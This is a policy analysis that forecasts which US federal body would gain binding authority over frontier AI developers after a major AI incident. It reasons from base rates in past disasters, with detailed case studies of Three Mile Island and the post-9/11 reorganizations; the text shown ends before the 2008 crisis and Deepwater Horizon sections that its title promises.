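# Which Body Would Control Frontier AI After a Disaster: The Record of Three Mile Island, 9/11, the 2008 Crisis and Deepwater Horizon

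## The question and how past disasters can answer it

After a disaster, governments often change who controls the activity that went wrong. They may create a new regulator, reorganize existing departments or give more power to an agency that already does the job. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) lists mining accidents, railroad accidents and cholera epidemics among the nineteenth-century events that triggered such changes. This report examines four more recent American disasters: the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, and the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

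Forecasters can use that record to think about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. If one of those models played a central role in a disaster, some American government body might gain power over the companies, and it would help to know in advance which one.

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors, in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. People often suppose that the accident led to the Commission's creation, but the new safety body that followed the accident belonged to the nuclear industry.

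### The forecasting question

The question is which United States body would hold binding authority over frontier AI developers 90 days, one year and three years after a major frontier AI incident. Several of these terms need precise definitions before anyone can assign a probability to an answer.

"AI incident" has no settled meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database counts situations in which AI caused or nearly caused real-world harm, another repository adds events that could cause harm, and recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to particular harms. For this forecast, a major incident is a sudden event that causes or nearly causes serious harm, that a company or federal agency publicly traces to a frontier model, and that officials and the public learn about at roughly the same time. The definition sets no minimum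 number of deaths, because Three Mile Island caused no known deaths and still belongs in the record. It also leaves out the government's reaction, because counting only incidents that led to hearings or new laws would assume part of the answer. The forecast measures time from the day the public learns of the incident, because a company may know about it for weeks before anyone else does.

Binding authority means a legal power to make a developer do or stop doing something, with a penalty for refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the usual forms of such power over private parties: issuing regulations, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. For the forecast, the power must also concern the training, testing or release of frontier models. An agency that enforces consumer protection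 law against AI companies does not count as the regulator of frontier AI on that basis alone, because that law applies to businesses generally.

By this standard, no federal body clearly held the authority in late 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to protect government systems and work with the private sector on AI security. The order sets up a voluntary period of early government access to models with advanced cyber capability and, The Washington Times (2026) reported, states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but under existing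 criminal laws that apply to whoever commits the break-in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, works through agreements with developers that support "voluntary product improvements", according to NIST (2026), the federal standards institute. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory. When the White House announced a further order and an industry accord on September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

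In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, used the word "licensing" for a federal framework that the administration had not published. A company may well hold back a model until officials are satisfied, whether or not a law requires it to. A forecaster should record such informal control separately from binding authority until a law or rule allows an official to punish a refusal. Otherwise, two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

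California, New York and Illinois have passed binding frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The forecast concerns federal bodies, so it must allow "no federal body" as an answer, which will be the correct one if nothing changes.

### Why a forecaster starts from the base rate

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the method from his own failure. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just made a similar guess, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40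 percent had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The expert also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the book took eight more years, and the ministry's schools never used it.

The team had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, extrapolating from their outline and finished chapters. In the second answer, the expert took the outside view, ignoring the project's details and considering what had happened to projects of that kind. The similar teams were the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a future one that their outcomes can help predict it. The 40 percent was a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that forecasters often use "base rate" more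 loosely, to mean the outside view as a whole or the reference class itself.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a first estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that her height is the city's average for women, and should guess higher on learning that her son plays center for his high school basketball team. The order matters because people who start from the details tend never to consider the average. The curriculum expert knew the other teams' record but did not connect it with his own forecast until Kahneman asked.

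News about AI policy doesn't show how often Congress acts after a disaster, or how often it chooses an existing agency over a new one. Yet the news makes the inside view easy to fall into, because anyone who follows it can name an agency that seems about to take charge, such as one whose director testified last week or one mentioned in a bill.

The method has weak points. Kahneman writes that the close match between the expert's figures and the book's actual delay was a fluke and proves nothing about the method. The general argument holds only if the forecaster chooses the reference class well. A reactor, a hijacking plot, a mortgage market and an oil well have little in common technically, and someone could fairly doubt that a rogue or misused AI model belongs with them. But in all four cases people blamed the existing arrangements for the harm, and officials had to decide whom to put in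 charge. That political similarity is enough to make the comparison a reasonable starting point. Four cases are too few for precise percentages, because recoding one of them moves a base rate by 25 points, and picking famous disasters introduces its own bias.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Only some disasters transform an industry's oversight. The standard explanation begins with the political scientist John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues come to Washington's attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon pictured three streams. The problem stream contains the problems that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists and advocates have already worked out. The politics stream consists of which party governs, what interest groups want and how politicians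 read the national mood. A policy window opens when someone can join the three, so that a widely recognized problem meets a ready proposal and a government willing to adopt it.

Kingdon's notion of a focusing event was loose enough to include a politician's personal experience. Birkland defined the term more narrowly in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or community or reveals that it could, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. He looks for effects over the following two years, and in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) he stresses that an event does not guarantee any change, though it can break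 a deadlock or speed up an existing trend.

The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez ended years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get as much attention but seldom lead to laws. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict, in which each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem and leaves less room for other accounts. They also cite research which found that repeated experience of the same problem created opportunities for policy change, but single events rarely did.

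While a policy window is open, advocates hurry to attach a proposal they already have to the new problem. Opponents, as Birkland describes it, gain by delaying until people stop asking what went wrong and start asking what the remedy costs. Proposals already in circulation before an incident are therefore valuable evidence for a forecaster. Balleisen likewise lists a government's earlier investment in blocked reforms among the factors that separate significant from cosmetic change, along with the severity of the harm and the presence of clear villains and victims.

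Scholars disagree about whether a slow disaster counts as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press but did not meet Birkland's definition, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the same pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. The forecasting question uses the narrower definition. AI harm that builds up over several years might also change policy, but the four disasters are weaker evidence about that kind of harm.

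The window for passing a law after a crisis closes quickly, yet Balleisen finds that regulatory change often takes a decade or more, citing the response to the 2008 crisis. Both can be true because a law may pass while the window is open and then need years of rule-writing. In this report, a body therefore "holds" authority from the day its legal power takes effect, even if it has hired no one and written no rules.

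### Coding what happened

Governments have many ways of responding to a crisis, and most of them leave authority where it was. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists these:

- replacing personnel
- improving information, through monitoring, assessment or disclosure
- delegating to private actors, such as insurers, or relying on firms to monitor themselves
- tightening standards
- raising penalties and liability
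- reorganizing institutions by combining, dividing, creating or elevating them
- paying for research on new technology
- using economic incentives

Reorganization can create a new body, and delegation can create a private one. Tighter standards and higher penalties usually strengthen whichever agency already enforces them, and a change of personnel may alter nothing else. Wiener adds that some crises lead to little change or only cosmetic change. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) suggests mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples, and cites the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a reform that needed no crisis.

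For forecasting, the list reduces to five outcomes.

| Outcome | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| New independent regulator | A new rule-making body whose heads the law shields from dismissal by the president at will | A new commission whose members the president can dismiss freely |
| New or reorganized executive agency | A new, merged or divided body whose head answers to the president or a cabinet secretary | A new name for the same staff and powers |
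| Empowered existing agency | A body older than the disaster that gains powers, money or staff because of it | Growth that Congress had already approved |
| Industry safety body | An organization that companies set up and pay for to inspect or set standards for themselves | A pledge with no organization behind it |
| No lasting change | None of the above remains in force three years after taking effect | — |

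The definition of an independent regulator has become harder to meet. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for stated causes. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress can probably no longer give that protection to any commission that wields executive power, which includes every form of binding authority described above. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case the same day. Congress could still create an AI commission with seats for both parties and a rule that decisions need a supermajority, but a forecaster would have to classify it as an executive agency. Past cases keep the classification that was correct under the law of their time, so a forecaster would compute the base rate from them first and then adjust it for the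 ruling.

One disaster can produce several outcomes. If three of four disasters strengthened an existing agency and two created a new one, the shares are 75 and 50 percent, which cannot serve as probabilities for rival answers because they add up to more than 100. Each case therefore needs one main outcome, defined as what the disaster did to the body that can issue binding orders to the firms whose activity caused or suffered it. If several bodies qualify, the main outcome is what happened to the one with the most direct power over the hazard. An industry safety body is the main outcome only when no public body gained such power. Under this rule, the nuclear industry's new organization is a secondary outcome of Three Mile Island, however much it improved the plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the body that could order a reactor to shut down.

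The forecaster then asks the same five questions of every case:

1. Who held authority over the firms before the disaster?
2. Who held it afterward?
3. What legal instrument made the change: a statute, which Congress passes, or some order or plan from the executive branch?
4. How long did the change take, counting from the disaster to the day it took effect?
5. Does the arrangement survive today?

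The first question prevents the mistake about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since a body that existed before the accident cannot be a product of it. The timing of a body's creation determines which of the three forecast dates a case can inform. A body that appeared after four years counts as new, but it is evidence against expecting one within three years. Whether a body survived has to be judged as of late 2026, and the answer can differ sharply from what it was a few years after the event. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department split its offshore drilling agency by order, and another order reunited it years later.

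## Three Mile Island: a stronger chairman and an industry safety body

The accident at Three Mile Island began at four in the morning on March 28, 1979, and melted part of the core of the plant's second reactor. Small amounts of radioactive gases and iodine escaped, with no detectable effect on anyone's health. The accident is still the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant.

### Who held authority in 1979

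A 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to encourage commercial nuclear power and also keep it safe. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the older commission tried to separate the two jobs. The commission set up a separate regulatory organization in 1957, moved the director of regulation to a different Maryland town in 1963, and gave the director a separate budget in 1971. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Its energy research and military work went to a new administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work went to the NRC, which opened on January 19, 1975.

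The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had binding authority over the industry when the accident happened. It licensed and inspected every commercial reactor, and could fine a reactor's owner or suspend its license. The president appointed the NRC's five commissioners and chose one as chairman.

Nobody at the NRC could use that authority alone. The law called the chairman the "principal executive officer" but gave all five members equal responsibility and authority in every decision. According to the fact sheet in the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), no NRC official reported to the chairman, and the five members jointly filled nearly 80 posts. The law also barred them from delegating their emergency powers to one member. During the accident, the staff therefore answered to a committee, and state and local officials received contradictory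 instructions.

### One administrator or five commissioners

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which reported on October 30, 1979. The most drastic proposal in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* was to abolish the five-member NRC and put a single administrator in charge of a new agency. The administrator would come from outside the NRC and serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but the president could dismiss the administrator at any time. The report called this an "independent agency in the executive branch", meaning one outside any cabinet department. It would count as an executive agency in the forecast.

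The investigators' reasons were mostly about management. They blamed the accident more on compounded human failures, including the NRC's, than on faulty equipment. The chairman and commissioners were unsure of their roles, and the offices below them worked in isolation from one another with little guidance. The agency put too much effort into licensing plants and too little into checking them once they were running. It also had no reliable way to ensure that reported safety problems were analyzed and resolved. A separate study, which the NRC commissioned from Mitchell Rogovin's law firm, reached a similar diagnosis. It described five equal commissioners dealing individually with office directors who ran their own "independent fiefdoms".

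GAO largely agreed with the criticism of the NRC, calling its performance slow, indecisive and cautious, but did not accept the proposed remedy. It thought a single administrator would be better at setting goals and settling issues on time, which the NRC had failed to do. But safety policy might change abruptly with each new administrator, whereas commissioners on staggered five-year terms would change it gradually. GAO also considered splitting the agency into a commission to make policy and an administrator to run daily regulation. It concluded that a commission was clearly superior for deciding policy, and that if Congress kept the existing structure, it should strengthen the chairman.

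The commissioners also wanted to keep the five-member commission, though not unanimously. John Ahearne, who became chairman in December 1979, wrote to the White House budget office the next month that he would personally have preferred the single administrator.

Carter had by then decided to keep the five commissioners. In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (December 7, 1979), he nonetheless said he agreed fully with the letter and spirit of the Kemeny recommendations. He promised a plan to make the chairman a real chief executive and said he would eventually appoint a chairman from outside the agency. He also promised an advisory committee to track progress on safety, which he created by executive order the following March. Carter wanted the industry to survive, citing events in Iran and the danger of relying on imported oil. He endorsed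 the NRC's pause in issuing new licenses but urged it to finish its reforms within six months.

### What the reorganization plan moved

Carter sent Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 to Congress on March 27. Such plans took effect unless Congress objected, under an authority that has since lapsed. The plan followed GAO's distinction between policy, which benefits from deliberation, and daily management, which needs someone in charge.

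| Function | Before the plan | Under the plan as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, rules and decisions in individual cases | The five commissioners | The five commissioners |
| Choosing the heads of the main offices | The five commissioners | The chairman proposes and the commissioners approve |
| Preparing the budget and major internal reorganizations | The five commissioners | The chairman prepares them and the commissioners approve |
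| Hiring other staff and running the agency | The commissioners and various subordinates | The chairman, who delegates the work to an executive director |
| Speaking for the agency | No single official | The chairman |
| Responding to an emergency | The five commissioners, who could not delegate | The chairman, who can delegate |

The last row matters most for a comparison with other disasters. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) transferred all the Commission's emergency functions to the chairman, including the power to declare an emergency, issue orders, set specific policies and advise the public. These powers applied only to emergencies at a particular facility or involving particular materials under NRC regulation. The chairman had to follow the Commission's general policies, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allowed, and give them a full report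 afterward.

Most of the commissioners thought the plan would make the agency worse. Ahearne presented their objections to Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne* (1980), though he noted that he disagreed. They said the plan combined the "worst features of the single administrator and collegial agency proposals". They mainly feared that a chairman without majority support could still frustrate the majority by controlling the staff and withholding information. They also expected the White House to gain influence over nuclear safety, because the president could appoint and remove the chairman.

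Through congressional hearings, the commissioners won part of what they wanted. Carter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980), dated May 5, gave the Commission a vote on four more senior appointments, including the executive director and the head of inspection and enforcement. The commissioners had asked for five. The amended plan also let any member, not only the chairman, propose people for the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, and it required the chairman to keep the other members "fully and currently informed". The commissioners did not get the right to take up any agency business by majority vote, a safeguard they had repeatedly requested. On May 30, the House rejected a resolution to block the plan, which was to take effect by October 1, 1980.

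A reorganization plan could move existing powers but not create new ones, so the White House left out funding for citizens' groups that contest reactor licenses. It expected the plan to leave spending unchanged. In June 1980, Congress used an ordinary statute to expand the NRC's legal power over companies, raising the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

### Emergency planning and the industry's own inspectors

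Carter gave a second body, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the lead in emergency planning outside nuclear plants. He told it to review, by June 1980, the emergency plans of every state with an operating reactor. Carter had proposed FEMA in 1978, before the accident, and it opened on April 1, 1979, four days after the accident began.

FEMA's new role gave it little direct power over reactor owners. In February 1980 the NRC asked the White House to clarify how the two agencies would divide the work, and noted that the law still required the NRC to review local plans when they affected licensing. The NRC had just proposed rules that would generally make its agreement to those plans a condition of a license. Inadequate plans could eventually lead to the shutdown of a running plant, which gave the NRC a further reason to use the power to close reactors that it had held before the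 accident.

The third recipient was a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities opened in Atlanta in December 1979, well before the reorganization plan reached Congress. Carter had called on the industry that month to build on its earlier steps by organizing itself to develop better safety standards and a program for training and testing operators.

INPO writes performance objectives for running a plant and sends teams that include people from other utilities to compare the plant's work with those objectives. The teams note strengths and weaknesses, and INPO scores the site from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). It shares useful lessons with other plants, usually without naming the plant they came from.

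INPO cannot fine a company or close its reactor. It has leverage because the companies depend on one another. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers, and an accident at one plant would damage every company's reputation. The companies also share financial losses through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer the industry founded in 1980. It now covers every American nuclear plant and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A company that ignored INPO would still have to face the NRC.

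INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much it contributed to the industry's later safety record. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the industry grew dependent on a cautious NRC and that many companies lost the training and habits needed to analyze risks themselves. If that is right, peer inspection supplemented public regulation, and the nuclear record is poor evidence that an industry body could replace a regulator.

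### The NRC since 2025

The 1980 arrangement lasted for decades without major change to the NRC's standing. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in which he blamed the agency for the small number of reactors built since 1978. He set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and ordered the NRC to cut staff, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its regulations by November 23, 2026.

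An earlier order, from February 2025, required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if it and the reviewers disagree (*How the NRC lost its independence*, 2026). The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under review the following February.

On June 13, 2025, the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, by email. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that he was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened, and that he called the firing contrary to law. A year later *Trump v. Slaughter* changed the law, and the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among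 the agencies whose members the president can now remove without cause.

At a House hearing in April 2026, all five NRC commissioners agreed that keeping the agency independent was critical to the future of nuclear energy (Nuclear News, *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*, 2026). In June the chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026). But three current officials had told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the NRC has legally counted as an executive agency, although it still has five members.

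The NRC has kept its legal powers and duties. The Regulatory Review notes that the statutes still require reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public, and that courts can overturn licenses that fall short. But a court would usually act after the NRC had granted the license, and judges lack the expertise of reactor engineers.

The agency also has fewer people to do the work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). In a September letter, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote that the rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, and asked how the NRC had judged the combined effect on safety (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). In April the commissioners had expected to meet the November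 deadline, but in September Nieh said the overhaul would run well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

The commissioners of 1980 were right to expect more presidential control, but it came mainly through rule reviews and the power of dismissal rather than the stronger chairman they had feared. The NRC now has part of what Kemeny's commission proposed, since its leaders serve at the president's pleasure. GAO's case for a commission is weaker as a result, because staggered terms cannot keep policy steady if a president can dismiss members before their terms end.

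### Coding the case

| Question | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| Who held authority before? | The NRC, through five commissioners acting together |
| Who held it afterward? | The NRC, with management and emergency powers in its chairman's hands |
| What instrument made the change? | A reorganization plan, with a statute that raised fines |
| How long did it take? | About 18 months, counting to October 1, 1980 |
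| Does it survive in late 2026? | Yes, but without protection from dismissal at will |

The main outcome is an empowered existing agency, and the secondary outcome is an industry safety body. The reorganization plan alone would be weaker support for this coding, because it mostly moved powers from the five-member commission to its chairman. But the higher fines justify the coding, because they gave the NRC more power over companies. The accident produced neither a new independent regulator nor the executive agency that the president's investigators had wanted.

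The NRC held authority at all three forecast dates. After 90 days, its powers had not changed. After one year, INPO was open and FEMA had its new assignment, but the reorganization plan had reached Congress only the day before. After three years, the stronger chairman and the higher fines were in place.

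## After 9/11: a new department and a new intelligence director

Three Mile Island left the existing regulator in charge of reactors. But within ten weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which hijackers seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people, Congress passed a law that took airline security away from the agency that regulated it. By the end of 2004, Congress had also created a new cabinet department and the post of intelligence director.

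| Date | Body | Instrument | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2001 | Office of Homeland Security | Executive order | 27 days |
| November 19, 2001 | Transportation Security Administration | Statute | 69 days |
| November 25, 2002 | Department of Homeland Security | Statute | 14 months |
| August 27, 2004 | National Counterterrorism Center | Executive order, then a statute that December | 35 months |
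| December 17, 2004 | Director of National Intelligence | Statute | 39 months |

### The White House office and the airport screeners

President Bush announced the Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. Ridge was to write a national strategy and coordinate the government's work against terrorism. According to the Department of Homeland Security's documentary history, more than 40 agencies then shared that work, and Congress paid for it through about 2,000 accounts. The executive order that created the office gave Ridge no control over those agencies' budgets and no power over any company.

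Before 9/11, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules for air travel, and the airlines hired private firms to screen passengers. After the attacks, both chambers of Congress wanted to take screening away from the airlines. The Senate voted unanimously to make the screeners federal employees, while House leaders preferred contractors under federal supervision. The final law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) within the Transportation Department and gave it a year to put federal screeners in nearly every commercial airport. The TSA took over the FAA's security powers on February 17, 2002.

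### Why Bush opposed a department and then proposed one

Members of both parties objected at once that Ridge needed a budget and legal authority. The White House answered that he had direct access to the president, meeting with him three or more times a day. Maltzman and Adams (2003), in *The Department of Homeland Security*, explain that Bush preferred a White House office because it gave him control. Such an office answers to the president alone, and by long tradition the president's advisers do not testify before Congress. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, warned that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, the war on terrorism would proceed "by a committee of 535 people".

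Congress could still make the office ineffective. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, added $15 billion to the president's spending requests over Ridge's objections. In March 2002 Byrd asked Ridge to testify. The White House refused, which strengthened the case for a department whose head would have to testify. Members of Congress also encouraged their allies in the agencies to resist Ridge, who had no statute to cite against them. He had told emergency managers in February that "there is no line of accountability" at the borders.

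In April 2002, Daniels hinted that the administration might accept a department like the one Senator Joseph Lieberman had proposed. In May, a Republican-controlled House committee cut $400 million from the budget request for the TSA, calling the new agency "out of control". Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security on June 6.

Maltzman and Adams conclude that Bush changed course because he learned that an office beyond Congress's reach would be too weak to do its job. They doubt that public pressure forced the reversal, since his approval rating stayed between 74 and 82 percent throughout the dispute. They also see a precedent in the space program. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957, President Eisenhower put a White House assistant in charge of space policy. Within a year he proposed creating NASA, which Congress later brought under closer control.

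Bush's version of the department limited what Congress and the public could learn about its work and gave the administration more freedom to hire and dismiss staff. The dispute over employees' rights held up the bill in the Senate until after Republicans won a majority there in the November elections. The Senate then passed it 90 to 9. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) judged that Bush "largely obtained what he wanted".

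### A plan from before the attacks

The basic design of the new department predated the attacks. On January 31, 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and recommended creating a National Homeland Security Agency. Tama (2011) recounts in *Reforming Homeland Security and Intelligence after 9/11* that The New York Times published no articles on the report, and that Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing.

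Representative Mac Thornberry turned the recommendation into a bill that March. It would have combined FEMA, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and several offices that protected infrastructure. Congress held hearings but took no further action. Lieberman introduced his first bill a month after the attacks, but it followed the same recommendations as Thornberry's and used similar language. Unlike Thornberry, Lieberman wanted a full cabinet department.

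This sequence closely fits Kingdon's account of a policy window. A forecaster who read Thornberry's bill in September 2001 could have named much of the future department's core, but would have badly underestimated its size, because Bush's plan went far beyond any other proposal.

### Which agencies moved

The department opened on January 24, 2003. It absorbed 22 agencies with nearly a quarter of a million employees, and most of the agencies joined on March 1. The Customs Service and the Secret Service came from the Treasury, and the Coast Guard and the TSA came from the Transportation Department. FEMA had been an independent agency. The immigration service came from the Justice Department, and the administration divided it. Its border inspectors joined those of the Customs Service in what is now Customs and Border Protection, and its investigators joined customs investigators in what is now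 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Plum Island laboratory, which studies animal diseases, came from the Agriculture Department.

The agencies that had tracked al-Qaeda before the attacks stayed where they were. The FBI remained in the Justice Department and lost little more than a center for protecting infrastructure. The CIA remained independent, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, remained in the Defense Department. Under Bush's proposal, the new department would combine their reports into a single daily picture of threats but would not control what they collected. Most of the work of combining reports soon went instead to a separate center under the CIA's director, which the National Counterterrorism Center absorbed in 2004.

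### The Director and the Pentagon's budget

Intelligence agencies had long escaped reorganization. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, cites the political scientist Amy Zegart's finding that the vast majority of proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before the attacks came to nothing. Zegart partly blames the agencies, whose routines and cultures make them slow to change. She also blames elected officials, who win few votes by repairing secret organizations, and a system of government that lets many departments and committees block reform.

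All of these obstacles appeared in 2004. In July, the 9/11 Commission proposed that one director should control the national intelligence budget. At the time, the CIA's director led the intelligence agencies in name, but the Defense Department spent most of the money. The department included the NSA and the agencies that ran spy satellites, whose work served both the president and soldiers in the field. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, argued that making these agencies answer to a second official could delay information that troops needed in battle. The country's top military officer also wanted their budgets to keep flowing through the defense secretary. In November, the Speaker of the House held back a vote on the bill to create the new director, although it had enough support to pass.

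The December compromise created the Director of National Intelligence and separated the job from running the CIA. The Director draws up the national intelligence budget, but the Pentagon keeps its intelligence agencies. The Director needs a department's consent to move $150 million or more out of one of its agencies in a year, or 5 percent or more of that agency's national intelligence money. The law also requires the president to carry it out without overriding the legal responsibilities of department heads, which gave the defense secretary grounds to resist a Director who tried to claim more power.

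The Director of National Intelligence gained some authority the following year. A commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons recommended combining the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions and putting them under the Director's budget authority. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed the idea, but Bush ordered the change anyway. Officials told Tama that it would not have happened without the commission. The obstacles Zegart describes can therefore be overcome, but in this case that took a second scandal and a president willing to overrule the FBI.

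### What the merger did to older missions

The size of the department puzzled scholars as much as Bush's change of mind. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (*Crisis Bureaucracy*, 2006) accept that he did not want to lose a major fight in Congress, but they think he had a stronger motive for making the department so large. The agencies that moved kept their earlier jobs, or "legacy mandates", such as cleaning up oil spills or admitting refugees, and took on new security duties with no promise of more money. They could do the new work only by spending less on the old, and the article argues that this served the administration's domestic policy aims.

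Cohen and colleagues infer the White House's motive partly from what it considered and promised. It pledged that the merger would cost nothing extra, pressed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides had identified risks to security, and was willing to consider including the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argue that these choices make little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older work. They concede that historians will have to settle how deliberately Bush and his advisers set out to weaken that work. Their evidence is stronger on the effects than on the motive.

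The Coast Guard is the best-documented example. In the two years before the attacks, it spent an average of 62 percent of its operating hours on work unrelated to homeland security. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that by the time of the transfer, its hours had fallen from pre-attack levels by 64 percent for environmental protection and 43 percent for marine safety enforcement. The merger cannot have caused all of these early declines, because the Coast Guard was already escorting ships into port and guarding harbors while it belonged to the Transportation Department, and it would probably have continued to do so in any department.

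Figures for the whole department are more relevant to the merger. The share of its resources going to non-security work fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006, while its total budget, excluding emergency money, barely grew. The true decline may have been smaller, because an agency inside a security department has some incentive to relabel its work as security.

Defenders of the merger can point out that Ridge's office could not make the agencies cooperate even with the president's full support. Maltzman and Adams therefore treat the department as a practical necessity rather than a maneuver. Merging agencies can also loosen their ties to the congressional committees that used to oversee them. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that after FEMA joined the department, states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more disaster money. However, states politically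 important to the president still had a higher rate of disaster declarations, and the study's data end before Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Katrina provided evidence for both sides of the debate over the merger. Critics of the department saw FEMA's poor response as proof that the merger had weakened preparation for natural disasters. But the Coast Guard, also part of the department, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans. The reorganization evidently did not ruin every older mission, though nobody can observe how the agencies would have performed without it.

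### The department and the Director's office in 2026

On the 25th anniversary of the attacks, Jeh Johnson, who ran the department under President Obama, called for the country to rethink and rebuild it. His *Homeland Security 25 Years Later* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department as outdated and "flawed from the start". In June 2026 Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, outlined a plan to turn its main parts into standalone bodies with more independence, according to *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By October the plan had become a bill to abolish the department, ICE and Customs and Border Protection, according to *Rep. Delia Ramirez Introduces Landmark Bill to Abolish DHS, ICE, and CBP* (Zhang, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Congress has so far enlarged part of the department instead,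 giving ICE about an extra $75 billion in a July 2025 budget law.

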